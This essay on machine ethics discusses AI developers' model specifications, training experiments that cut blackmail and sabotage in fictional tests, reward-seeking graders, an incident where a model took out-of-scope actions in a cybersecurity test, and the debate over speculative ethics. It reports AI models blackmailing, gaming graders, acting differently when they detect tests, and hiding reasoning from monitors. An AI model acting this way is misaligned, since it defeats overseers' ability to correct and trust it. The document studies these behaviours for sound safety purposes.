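In *Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Mathias Risse considers a future in which people live with machines that are intellectually, and possibly morally, superior to them. He calls this highly speculative, but he thinks AI gives new relevance to moral debates that many people used to find arcane. One example is the debate between Hume and Kant, whose views have different implications for human rights.

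The health agency's agent wants to detain the train's passengers without a hearing. If Hume is right, a superintelligent agent would respect their right to a hearing only if it cared about that right or had some other use for respecting it. The passengers would have to rely on whoever trained the agent and whoever could stop it. If Kant is right and the agent is fully rational, it would treat them as ends in themselves, however slow they seemed to it. But Kant bases this status on the capacity for rational agency, which newborn babies don't yet have and some people with severe dementia have lost. Human rights also protect these people, so a Kantian machine would need some further reason to respect the rights of everyone on the train. On Kant's view, a fully rational machine would also be an end in itself, so we could wrong it by deleting it.

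Risse also thinks the central idea of human rights, that human life is inviolable, implicitly assumes that humans rank above other forms of life and merit more protection. Morally superior machines would call that ranking into question.

People probably have rights because their lives can go well or badly, rather than because they rank highest morally. A saint has no stronger right to a fair trial than a pickpocket does. If rights depended on moral rank, people would lose their claim to them once something ranked higher, but if rights depend on having a life that can go well or badly, a morally better machine would not affect them. People who accept this account will find it harder to explain why a pig has so much less protection, since its life can also go well or badly.

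### Obedience and judgment

AI companies try to train their models to be good rather than relying on intelligence to make them so. Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how OpenAI wants its models to behave, set out what each company aims for in training.

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. The others are harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, but should remain faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct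 their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and developers.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage that limits how far a model may rely on its own judgment. OpenAI warns that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what someone really wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that she could regret it, but she decides whether to send it. The model must also support attempts to correct it or shut it down, and tell people when it disagrees with a decision.

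Mowshowitz contrasts these rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution, and thinks the difference has grown. OpenAI dropped a section on loving humanity when it cut back its style guidance, and he objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style.

The two companies are closer on shutdown. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to develop good values and judgment, but also to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight during the current stage of AI development. Claude may openly refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not lie, commit sabotage or resist shutdown to get its way. Neither company wants an agent that always acts on its own conscience. Both would presumably want the claims agent to refuse to send the slow-leak letter. They might disagree if the insurer lawfully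 told the agent not to mention losses that customers had forgotten to claim, because Anthropic gives Claude somewhat more room to decide that silence would be dishonest.

The best argument for accepting correction is that training may have failed without anyone noticing. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the new claims agent has seriously bad values. If its values are good, accepting correction does a little harm, say 1 unit, because people will sometimes overrule it when it is right. If its values are bad, resisting correction does much more harm, say 100 units, because nobody can fix it. The expected harm is then 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 if it accepts correction and 0.1 × 100 = 10 if it resists. These numbers are invented, but accepting correction has the lower expected harm unless bad values are very unlikely or overruling a good agent does great damage.

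The calculation assumes that the people correcting the agent are reasonably decent. A would-be dictator could "correct" an agent that refused his illegal orders, so the argument supports correction by overseers who answer to courts or voters. A model also learns in training to accept correction, and this tendency, like honesty, may fail to carry over to new situations.

### Training on examples and training on reasons

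Kutasov and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested how far training carries over. They used fictional situations, like the one with Kyle, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of these tests on average. The researchers then gave copies of it different kinds of extra training and measured the amount in tokens (words or pieces of words).

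| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, but with the AI discussing its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of examples with ethical reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

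The first set of examples helped surprisingly little, even though the AI behaved well in all of them. To get examples with more ethical reasoning, the researchers told the model writing them to think carefully about its obligations and be open about its uncertainty. They deleted these instructions before training so that Claude would learn to reason this way without them.

The advice consisted of ordinary conversations in which a person could achieve something reasonable by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the AI helped them think it through. None of the conversations involved a threat to shut the AI down or emails for it to search. Yet 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the test. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude had revised each one to fit the relevant part of the constitution, and when the researchers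 left out that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

The model trained on advice also did best in a broader automated check for misbehaviour. Training on situations like the test did not improve results on such checks. Anthropic had trained an earlier released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on situations like the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training, so the low blackmail rate did not mean the problem was solved.

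Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and made-up stories about AIs behaving well. In a large version of this experiment, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Models trained on the documents kept their advantage through later reinforcement learning. But that later training was itself meant to make them less harmful, so it was an easy test of whether good behaviour lasts. Training that rewarded something else, such as closing insurance claims quickly, would have been a harder test.

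This is good evidence against the idea that intelligence determines how a machine behaves. A few million words of advice can hardly have changed how intelligent Claude Sonnet 4 was, but they changed its conduct a great deal. Reasons worked better than examples, which might please a Kantian, but they worked as training material, and another developer could have supplied bad ones. An and Du's small model learned to reason as a utilitarian or a deontologist, depending on the training material they gave it.

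Some results suggest that Claude's good behaviour depends partly on its sense of being Claude. In one of the sabotage tests, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had another name. Models that had read about the constitution answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and Opus 4.5 still did. Kutasov and colleagues think a model may behave like the AIs it has read about in fiction when its safety training doesn't cover a situation.

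Jack Lindsey, who leads work at Anthropic on what happens inside models, was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This does not contradict Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some ethical training can carry over to very different situations, but whose own first set of examples generalised poorly. Their finding does not show that ethical training usually carries over, or that a developer can tell beforehand which situations it will reach.

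### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to do whatever its grader, a person or a program, scores highly. If the grader rewards honesty, a model may become honest, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and provide that, which researchers call reward-seeking. An honest model and a reward-seeking one would behave identically as long as the grader rewarded honesty and the reward-seeking model thought it was being graded.

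To tell them apart, a tester has to create a case where the grader rewards something different from what everyone else wants. Suppose she teaches the claims agent that its grader rewards closing files quickly, while the insurer wants every claim decided correctly. She then gives it a claim that it can close today only by ignoring the plumber's report. If it ignores the report, but reads such reports carefully whenever it thinks the grader rewards accuracy, it is probably trying to please the grader. She could run the same test on versions of the agent saved at different stages of its training. If later versions ignored the report more often, training would probably be making the agent more reward-seeking.

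That would be worrying, because developers use reinforcement learning to make models more capable, and the same training could also make them more concerned with their grader. The methods in *Teaching Claude Why* may not prevent this, since Kutasov and colleagues do not believe those methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flaws in how its training rewards it.

A model's written reasoning sometimes shows whom it is trying to please. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, it will be harder to learn why a model behaved well, just as knowing this becomes more important. Lindsey's team is working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

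Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that, in nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took actions that were outside the test's intended scope and affected real people or organisations. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute already disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models knew they were in a test. In its new Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even if the situation looks like a test, unless explicitly instructed otherwise. That rule is sensible, but a reward-seeking model would have a reason to follow it only where it expected someone to grade its compliance.

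### How far a clean record supports confidence

Suppose a tester gives the claims agent 10,000 files and it never sends a false letter. If it sent one in 0.03 per cent of cases, the chance of a clean record would be 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The tester can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 0.03 per cent. An insurer with a million claims a year might still send almost 300 false letters. The calculation also works only if real files resemble the test files, the agent treats both alike, and the agent in use is the one that was tested, so it doesn't apply to a new version with different training and greater abilities.

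Anthropic faces this problem on a larger scale. In August 2026 it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). One argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that experience with earlier models makes severe, hidden misalignment throughout a newer model's behaviour unlikely. Anthropic acknowledges that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, either of which would weaken this argument.

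METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

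This matters for the insurer because confidence based on a model's limited ability becomes less justified as models become more capable. If the present claims agent is safe because it couldn't hide a fraud from the auditors, its clean record doesn't show that a cleverer version would be honest. Good values would be a better reason for confidence, but they are harder to establish. Ajeya Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that training may just have taught models to do well on the companies' alignment tests.

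Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, judged most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about alignment in the future. Both judgments are reasonable, because the evidence that current models are aligned is mostly about situations that people can still check.

Sonnet 4.5 passed the test its developers trained it for and misbehaved elsewhere, so passing a single test doesn't prove that a later model is safe. The experiments with advice show that developers can greatly improve a model's behaviour in situations they didn't train it for, so we have no reason to assume that capable systems must behave badly. But those experiments mostly used small and medium-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence that the methods will keep working as models become more capable. Good grades alone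 can't show whether a model is honest or reward-seeking, so developers should check each new model for reward-seeking during training.

The insurer can therefore use the old agent's record to decide what to test, but shouldn't count it as the new version's record. The tests should also include files in which the new version could cheat a claimant and has good reason to think nobody would find out.

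## Whether to debate the ethics of capacities that do not yet exist

An insurer can test a new AI claims agent because a software company has already built it. But philosophers began arguing about whether machines could deserve blame or have rights when such machines existed only in fiction and research proposals. Critics call this speculative ethics, meaning ethical debate about technologies that may never exist. They think it wastes effort and misleads people. Defenders think ethicists who wait for a technology to arrive may be too late to influence it.

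Some of these capacities now exist, since researchers can measure how well a language model handles a moral dilemma. But nobody knows how to tell whether a machine is conscious, and no existing machine clearly deserves blame. Universities, regulators and AI companies still have to decide how much work to put into questions about machines that would deserve blame.

### Nordmann's three charges

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made the best-known case against speculative ethics in *If and Then* (2007). His subject was nanotechnology, which is engineering on the scale of atoms and molecules. Some people expected it to lead to machines that read minds and bodies that never age, and ethicists had begun to debate whether these would be good things. Nordmann makes three charges against them:

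1. They begin with a mere possibility, an "if", and go on to treat it as a coming fact that demands action now.
2. Ethical attention is scarce, and they waste it on improbable futures while real developments go unexamined.
3. Some of their questions are unintelligible.

One of his examples is a proposal by the futurologist Ian Pearson and others that if machines gain ever more agency, "we need to adjust our criminal codes to hold machines responsible". The condition describes machines that nobody had built, but the conclusion is that legislators need to act now.

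### Losing the "if"

Nordmann's clearest example is about ageing. If doctors could stop people from ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of killing. That question is fair, but he thinks it easily turns into the accusation that anyone who doubts the research is complicit in murder, even though nobody has shown that the treatment is possible.

A graph can have the same effect. In 2002, paralysed patients could spell out words on a computer by concentrating, at 2 bits a minute. Four years later they had reached 40 bits a minute, about five letters. Notes from a workshop suggested that at this rate they might match the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objects that spelling by concentration is not an early stage of transmitting thoughts, so no trend led from one to the other. People could make the same mistake with AI. A model's scores on tests of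 moral reasoning might rise every year without the model getting any closer to feeling guilt, because the tests don't measure guilt.

He contrasts this with the response to global warming. People first checked whether the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it, and nobody called for an ethics of life under water.

Nordmann is less fair to Nick Bostrom. In 2006 Bostrom wrote that assuming human-level AI to be impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. He concluded that it was important to consider the possibility that people would build it within 50 years. Nordmann calls this prospect "incredible", a word few people would use today, and accuses Bostrom of treating an uncertain event as if it were as likely as not. But Bostrom asked people only to consider the possibility, which would be sensible even if the chance were one in ten.

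More careful reasoning can answer this charge of carelessness. "If machines can one day act for moral reasons, legislators may have to decide whether to punish them" is true whether or not such machines ever arrive, and it doesn't require legislators to do anything yet. Conditional claims can still add to the hype about AI, because the people who repeat them may drop the condition. The philosopher Seth Lazar, who defended ethical work on future AI in 2025, is too optimistic in thinking that they cannot plausibly do so. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, noticed that the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for ethical debate about it. Philosophers who discuss a predicted device make it look more credible, so an AI company might also be glad to sponsor a conference on the duties of its future agents.

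*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) makes Nordmann's charge against warnings that AI could escape human control and destroy humanity. It reviews 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and finds many bold claims with little support, and few discussions of who owns the infrastructure that AI runs on or how politics might affect the outcome. Some of the papers connect the danger to machines becoming conscious. One supposes that AI will develop motives as it becomes aware of its "own mortality". Another says the near future ends and the distant future begins when machines become self-conscious, but acknowledges that people dispute whether this can happen.

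Those papers do seem to drop the "if". But a machine could be dangerous without being conscious, like Bostrom's pi-calculating machine, so the objection does not answer the stronger arguments for concern. Bareis and colleagues also hold that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, only judge how plausible they are. This is true of the whole story of machines taking charge, but researchers can test parts of it, such as whether a model threatened with shutdown will resort to blackmail. Bareis and colleagues collected their papers in September 2024, before much of that testing was done.

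### How to spend scarce attention

The editors of a book on nanotechnology had argued that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being unprepared for a real one. Nordmann and Rip reply that this ignores the other problems ethicists could be working on. Their example is brain implants, where ethicists worried about machines that might someday read thoughts and mostly overlooked deep-brain stimulation, an existing treatment that helps people with Parkinson's disease but can also alter their moods and even personalities.

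Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that the issue of speculation is a distraction. In her view, we should ask which work is most valuable, and knowing how speculative a topic is doesn't answer that question. A rule against speculation would leave scientists without ethical guidance and exclude some of the most important projects in ethics. It can also be worth preparing for something unlikely if it would be bad enough, which is why homeowners buy fire insurance even though most houses never burn down.

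Suppose an insurance regulator has one ethics team for one year. The team could check whether the claims software now in use underpays people from poor neighbourhoods. If this has a 90 per cent chance of success and success would protect 1,000 people, the project protects 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 people on average. The team could instead write rules for machines that really are morally responsible, so that insurers can't use them to escape their own debts. If there is a 2 per cent chance that such machines will arrive, and the rules would then protect 100,000 people, this project protects 0.02 × 100,000 = 2,000 people on average, which is more than the first, although it will probably help nobody.

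But nobody knows whether 2 per cent is the right figure, and the two projects are equally good if the probability is 0.9 per cent. Suppose one expert says 10 per cent and another says 0.01 per cent. The rules protect 10,000 people on the first estimate and ten on the second. The ordinary average is about 5 per cent, which makes the rules the better project. But that average depends almost entirely on the higher estimate, and would hardly change if the second expert said one in a billion. The regulator could instead use the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two estimates multiplied together. That gives about 0.3 per cent, which makes the check on existing software better. The ranking therefore depends on how the regulator combines the two estimates, and further calculation can't settle which method is right.

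People can also inflate the stakes, moving a project from second priority to first by imagining a disaster ten times as large. De Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, notes that risk usually means probability multiplied by impact, but the probabilities may be unknown for a new technology. She still allows that a very large possible impact can justify attention to an unlikely outcome.

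The regulator can make some progress by asking what it would lose by waiting. If it could write good rules within a year of the first responsible machine, it should check the existing software first. Waiting would do more harm if the rules would take ten years, or if insurers would by then have made millions of customers sign contracts that blame the software for every mistake. The number of people already working on a problem also matters, because the first careful paper on a subject usually adds more than the hundredth. Nordmann and Rip counted more than 100 papers and reports on the ethics of nanotechnology. They may have been right that there was too much speculative work, even if Roache was right that some of it was valuable.

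### Whether the debate distracts from present harms

In 2020, Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk argued that debates about robot rights serve the concerns of the privileged at the expense of urgent problems, such as biased software, the exploitation of workers and the loss of privacy. These problems fall hardest on the people with the least power. Separately, they also deny that robots are the sort of thing that could have rights. *The Ethics of AI Value Chains* (2023) lists artificial moral agents among speculative concerns, and endorses the view that researchers should disregard such concerns and attend to real, present harms.

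*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides some evidence on whether concern about future risks displaces concern about present ones. People exposed to apocalyptic warnings about AI remained just as alert to its present dangers. According to the University of Zurich, Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks does not automatically draw attention away from present ones.

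That result is about public concern, and people can worry about two issues at once, but a funding agency can't spend the same money on both. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) compares work on the moral status of machines with work on algorithmic bias. It finds similar levels of publication but large differences in funding and in how far policymakers take up the results. It does not show that either kind of research displaces the other, and it accepts that questions about machine consciousness are intellectually serious. It argues that institutions may not be directing their efforts to where the documented harms are.

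Research on machine moral agency can also help with present harms. Suppose the claims agent rejects more valid claims when the claimant's spelling is poor. This harms people now, and a researcher who checks whether the agent can learn to ignore spelling is also testing its moral competence. Whether software can be responsible for a decision also matters now to anyone whose insurer is blaming the software. Similarly, *The Ethics of AI Value Chains* argues that the speculative concerns are extensions of problems people can already observe in how companies make and use AI. But some research, such as a paper on whether conscious robots should have the vote, would not help claimants with poor spelling.

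Some philosophers defend asking even the most distant questions. *Speculating About Robot Moral Standing* reports David Gunkel's view that ethics has to "stress-test" the limits of existing moral positions, because this is how morality develops. People once thought it absurd that animals might have a claim to decent treatment. This is a good reason to let philosophers ask whether robots could have rights, but it doesn't show how many of them should spend their careers on the question.

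### Whether the questions make sense

One of Nordmann's two main reasons for calling some speculative questions unintelligible is that we can't imagine being a different kind of creature. Someone can wish to play the piano like Glenn Gould, because she knows what it is to practise and improve. But Nordmann thinks nobody can say whether humanity would be better off if more people were like Gandhi or Martin Luther King, and he wonders whether a crowd of them would start beating each other up.

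His other reason is that judging a distant future requires a standard. An eternally fixed human nature is implausible, and today's way of life may be irrelevant by then. Announcing what will be good for future people is paternalistic, but leaving everything to them means giving up on ethics.

Roache set this charge aside. She thought the problem arguably did not exist, but had no space to explain why.

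The argument about imagination is an objection to debates about improving human beings and has little force against debates about machines. We don't have to imagine being a machine to ask whether one could act for moral reasons. Semler asks whether an agent without feelings could understand that lying is wrong, which is a question about concepts we already have. Nordmann himself accepts this use of imaginary cases. He says philosophers take such scenarios "seriously enough to generate insights" but not seriously enough to believe them. His example is asking what body and mind you would choose if you could.

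The argument about standards is harder to answer, because technology can change morality. *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (Brey, 2012) describes a method by Boenink, Swierstra and Stemerding that tries to predict such changes. For example, people's idea of human responsibility may change once expert systems help them make decisions. Children who grow up with claims agents that apologise may come to mean something different by "responsible". If we concluded today that no machine in 2060 will be responsible for anything, our conclusion might not apply to what they mean by the word.

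But we often make decisions for people who may not share our standards. A parliament that passes a pension law binds people who are still at school. It acts on the best reasons it has at the time, records them and leaves the law open to repeal. Ethicists can likewise record their reasons for conclusions about future machines and leave those conclusions open to revision.

Some questions, however, are too vague to answer. "Would morally perfect machines be right to replace us?" has no answer until someone explains what moral perfection is and whether "replace" means taking our jobs or killing us. This vagueness is a good reason to reject or improve that question, but not to reject the one about lying.

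### The case for starting early

In 1980 David Collingridge described a dilemma about controlling technology. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what effects it will have. By the time everyone can see the effects, people and businesses depend on the technology and changing it is expensive.

AI agents that decide insurance claims could be designed to store the information behind each decision. An engineer can add this cheaply while the software company is still designing the agent, but she may not think of it because no claimant has yet demanded to know why an agent rejected a claim. Ten years later, thousands of claimants may be demanding reasons from hundreds of insurers whose systems never stored that information. The insurers could replace the systems at great expense, but nobody could recover the reasons for the old decisions.

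James Moor, who distinguished the four kinds of ethical machine, argued in 2005 that we need better ethics for emerging technologies. He thought ethical problems increase as a technology's effect on society grows. He wanted ethicists to work with scientists and engineers during development rather than judge the finished product, and to keep revising their conclusions as the technology changed.

One way out of Collingridge's dilemma is to build technology that people can easily change later. De Jong points out that designers still need foresight to know which parts should be easy to change. A flexible design also would not prevent some harms that come from a technology's basic capabilities. For example, a large quantum computer might break the encryption that protects private messages.

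De Jong would choose the method to suit the age of the technology. Ethicists can study the consequences of a well-developed technology, but when a technology is very new, they should study what people are promising about it, who makes the promises and who will have to live with the results. Suppose a software company advertises a future claims agent with "a conscience of its own". We can ask why the company wants insurers to believe this, and whether cheated customers would find it harder to sue, without predicting whether the company will succeed. This avoids much of the guesswork that Nordmann dislikes. He recommends a similar approach, asking how credible a promise is and whether it would solve a problem that people already recognise.

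Brey is more willing to forecast. In his method, anticipatory technology ethics, he examines a technology at three levels. The first is the technology itself, a collection of techniques such as those for splitting atoms. The second is artifacts, the things people make with the technology, and the third is applications, the particular ways of using those artifacts.

| Level | Brey's examples | AI agents |
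|---|---|---|
| Technology | Nuclear energy produces radioactive waste | Training gives a model tendencies that nobody can read off its settings |
| Artifact | A smartphone stores and shares its user's location | A claims agent can send letters and make payments |
| Application | A company runs a power plant and ignores the neighbours' concerns about noise and pollution | An insurer lets the agent refuse claims and gives customers no human to appeal to |

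Problems at the technology level are the easiest to predict. People knew that nuclear power would produce waste before they knew what the power stations would look like. We can likewise expect trouble checking the values of any agent that learns them through training, whether it handles insurance or runs a hospital ward, and whether or not it is a moral agent.

At this level, Brey would mostly consult engineers. For artifacts and applications, he would also use forecasting studies and consult historians, sociologists and marketing experts. The ethicist then turns each value into something she can check. If privacy means that people can control who sees information about them, she asks whether the planned device gives them that control. For the claims agent, she might ask whether customers can find out what actually led it to refuse their claims. Brey provides a long checklist of values but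 warns that checklists miss new problems, such as the rights of robots, which most of them leave out.

Forecasting is the weak point in debating these capacities early. Brey criticises an earlier method, ETICA, for taking many of its predictions from ethics and computer-science papers that had not used any forecasting methods. If ethicists take their predictions from other ethicists, many papers can agree without any independent evidence. As each paper cites the last, a claim about what would follow if a capacity existed can easily become a claim that it will exist.

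*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) calls its method a form of speculative ethics because it deals with technologies that often do not exist yet. It justifies this by the speed of development and by large companies' plans to put assistants into products with billions of users. Companies now sell such assistants, so the speculation was not far ahead of the technology.

### Lazar's four conditions

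Lazar thinks the case for debating a technology's ethics in advance is especially strong when the technology is advancing rapidly, when little time may pass between a discovery and its widespread use, when the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and when people have some influence over which one occurs. He considers AI a better candidate for such debate than human cloning. An ethicist can advise on whether to permit cloning but can hardly change how it works, whereas developers can design AI systems to behave differently.

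Whether machine moral agency meets the conditions depends on which capacity we mean.

| Condition | Agents that make moral decisions unsupervised | Conscious machines that deserve blame |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress | Yes | Unclear, because researchers disagree about how to detect consciousness |
| Short gap between discovery and use | Yes, a software update can reach every customer | Probably, if they run on ordinary computers |
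| Very good and very bad outcomes | Yes | Yes, we might punish the innocent or excuse the guilty |
| Means of influence | Yes, including training, testing and liability law | Few, because nobody knows which design choices would matter |

Lazar also sets a limit, which he calls the technological horizon. It takes in the futures we can understand reasonably well from what we know about present AI and institutions, such as one in which a few companies supply claims agents to every insurer. A world run by machines that choose their own goals, with a new economy and new laws, may be beyond the horizon, because we would have to guess about the machines, the economy and the laws all at once.

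Within the horizon, he still wants ethicists to identify particular dangers and opportunities that a capacity would create, rather than predict how the world will turn out. For example, a few large technology companies already have great power in the economy, and he expects the arrival of AI agents to increase it. He presents this as one tendency among many, which other forces might cancel.

Researchers showed early on that careless use of machine learning would discriminate against minorities, and Lazar thinks their warnings are one reason the harm has been smaller than they feared. We can't check this directly, since nobody can observe a world without the warnings. But algorithmic bias is now one of the main harms that critics of speculation want people to study instead, and some of the research on it began by anticipating harms that had not yet happened.

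The horizon is imprecise because it includes "plausible extensions" of current systems, and people disagree about what is plausible. Lazar suspects that it includes even AI that would transform every part of society, since the same companies will probably build it from similar parts. The horizon works for questions about what a system can do, but not for questions about consciousness, because philosophers disagree about whether today's models are conscious even though they know roughly how engineers build them. They could have the same disagreement about a model in 2035 if it has a similar design.

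Even so, Lazar thinks philosophers can do useful work on radically different machines without predicting what they will be like. They can find out which assumptions of our moral theories would fail. Most theories assume that a person can't divide in two or merge with someone else, but software can do both. Suppose the claims agent that lied to a customer has since split into two copies, and one copy has merged with an accounting program. It is hard to say whether the unmerged copy or the merged program should apologise to the customer, and a theory of responsibility that has no answer will need changes before anyone applies it to software.

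### How much authority speculation can claim

Ethicists who study distant possibilities should also be careful about what they conclude. *Speculating about technology in ethics*, an essay on the University of Oxford's practical ethics blog, suggests that the more ethicists have to guess about a technology, the less practical authority they should claim for their conclusions.

The essay's main example is a completely safe pill that removes fatigue. Asking whether a surgeon should have to take it before a long operation can teach us something about a surgeon's duties. But it can't settle what the Royal College of Surgeons should say about modafinil, a real drug that keeps people awake, because modafinil has side effects, works differently in different people and affects their sleep afterwards.

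Ethicists sometimes imagine technologies that they are clearly not proposing to build. Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson imagined a God Machine, a computer that changes people's intentions whenever they are about to do something very harmful, to study what freedom is and why it is valuable. The moral zombies that Véliz and Semler disagree about have a similar purpose. They can help us decide what responsibility requires, but not whether a regulator should license a claims agent. Grunwald likewise thinks that such speculation has a place in philosophy but is not applied ethics.

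A reader who commented on the Oxford essay added that people could usefully discuss atomic bombs in 1939 because they already knew about uranium fission, and building a bomb required engineering but no new science. The same distinction is useful for AI. Building an agent that handles claims for months without supervision is mostly an engineering problem, so practical advice about it is reasonable. We don't have the science to say what would make a machine conscious, so advice about conscious machines should be more tentative.

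The rule also applies to sceptics. The essay warns against concluding from today's technology that a more advanced version will never exist. Someone who argues that no machine could ever keep a promise, because a current model forgets its promises between conversations, is also guessing about the future.

The essay goes too far in claiming that debating imaginary technologies can yield only theoretical knowledge, not practical recommendations. Some recommendations are right whichever guess about the technology turns out to be true. For example, an insurer should compensate customers whom its AI agent cheats, whether or not the agent is a moral agent, so legislators don't have to wait for philosophers to settle that question.

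The proposal to change criminal codes so that machines can be punished is different, because it makes sense only if a machine can be responsible and something can count as punishing it. Legislators could hold companies responsible for crimes their AI agents commit, and wait to punish the agents themselves until someone can explain how punishing one would differ from repairing it.

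## What the debate before language models got right and wrong

From about 2004, when Floridi and Sanders published their definition of a moral agent, until 2021, philosophers and engineers argued about machines that make moral decisions, though hardly any such machines existed. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a few years companies were selling agents that could handle an insurance claim. We can now compare the claims made in that debate with what happened, so legislators who wait for philosophers can see how well philosophers have done in the past.

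A claim that does badly in this comparison may still have been true when it was made. In 1980 it was true that no computer could beat the world chess champion, and it remained true until a computer did so in 1997. That match also showed that anyone who had predicted it would never happen was wrong from the start. Whether people followed a recommendation doesn't show whether it was good advice.

The best test case is a dispute about whether to build artificial moral agents. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, the ethicists van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) rejected six reasons for building them. They defined an artificial moral agent as a robot that reasons about moral situations without real-time human input, and whose reasoning goes beyond safety and security. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, defended such machines for some purposes. Poulsen, Byford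 and colleagues (2019), in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, replied to each reason in turn, though the eight authors wrote separately and often disagreed. One of them, the roboticist Alan Winfield, had built some of the few working prototypes and agreed with van Wynsberghe and Robbins on several points.

### Inevitability

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, two early machine ethicists, thought artificial moral agents were in a weak sense inevitable because robots were moving into hospitals, homes and armies. Matthias Scheutz added that any everyday decision becomes a moral one if someone might get hurt. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that a kettle can also hurt someone, as can a phone that leaks private data, but nobody thinks kettles need moral reasoning. They distinguish being in a moral situation from having a moral role. Their example is Corti, an AI system that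 lives depend on because it listens to emergency calls. It alerts the operator when a caller's speech and breathing suggest a heart attack, and the operator makes the decision.

Formosa and Ryan agree about kettles, but point out that a self-driving car about to crash has no time to consult a human. The philosopher Fabio Fossa, in Poulsen and colleagues, thinks Corti is a poor example because it never does the whole job. If people need moral judgment to do a job, giving the whole job to a machine includes giving it the moral part, whether or not anyone intended that.

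Fossa's argument fits the insurer's claims agent well. The insurer wanted to spend less on clerks and had no interest in delegating moral decisions, but whoever settles claims also has to decide whether to deceive people. But the insurer did not have to give the agent the whole job. It could have used the agent to advise a clerk who makes the decision, as emergency services use Corti. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins were therefore right that these machines were not inevitable, and Winfield agreed with them.

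The most accurate prediction was conditional. Alejandro Rosas, another of the eight, argued that a machine with one narrow task, such as a cash machine, can manage with rules its programmers worked out in advance. But an AI that could learn facts about any subject, including how people treat each other, and act freely in the world would need moral reasoning of its own. Rosas was thinking of robots that walk around. Language models instead learned about this range of subjects from text, and nobody could list in advance the moral rules for every subject their users bring up.

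Besides their six reasons, Van Wynsberghe and Robbins discuss complexity. Some machine ethicists argued that if engineers can't predict what a complex robot will do, the robot needs moral competence to govern itself. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict where the robot works. For example, nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, but this is harmless because it only plays Go. Robbins later called a similar approach "envelopment", after the way a dishwasher does its work inside a box. Formosa and Ryan reply that keeping self-driving cars on enclosed roads would leave all other roads to human drivers, who are more dangerous.

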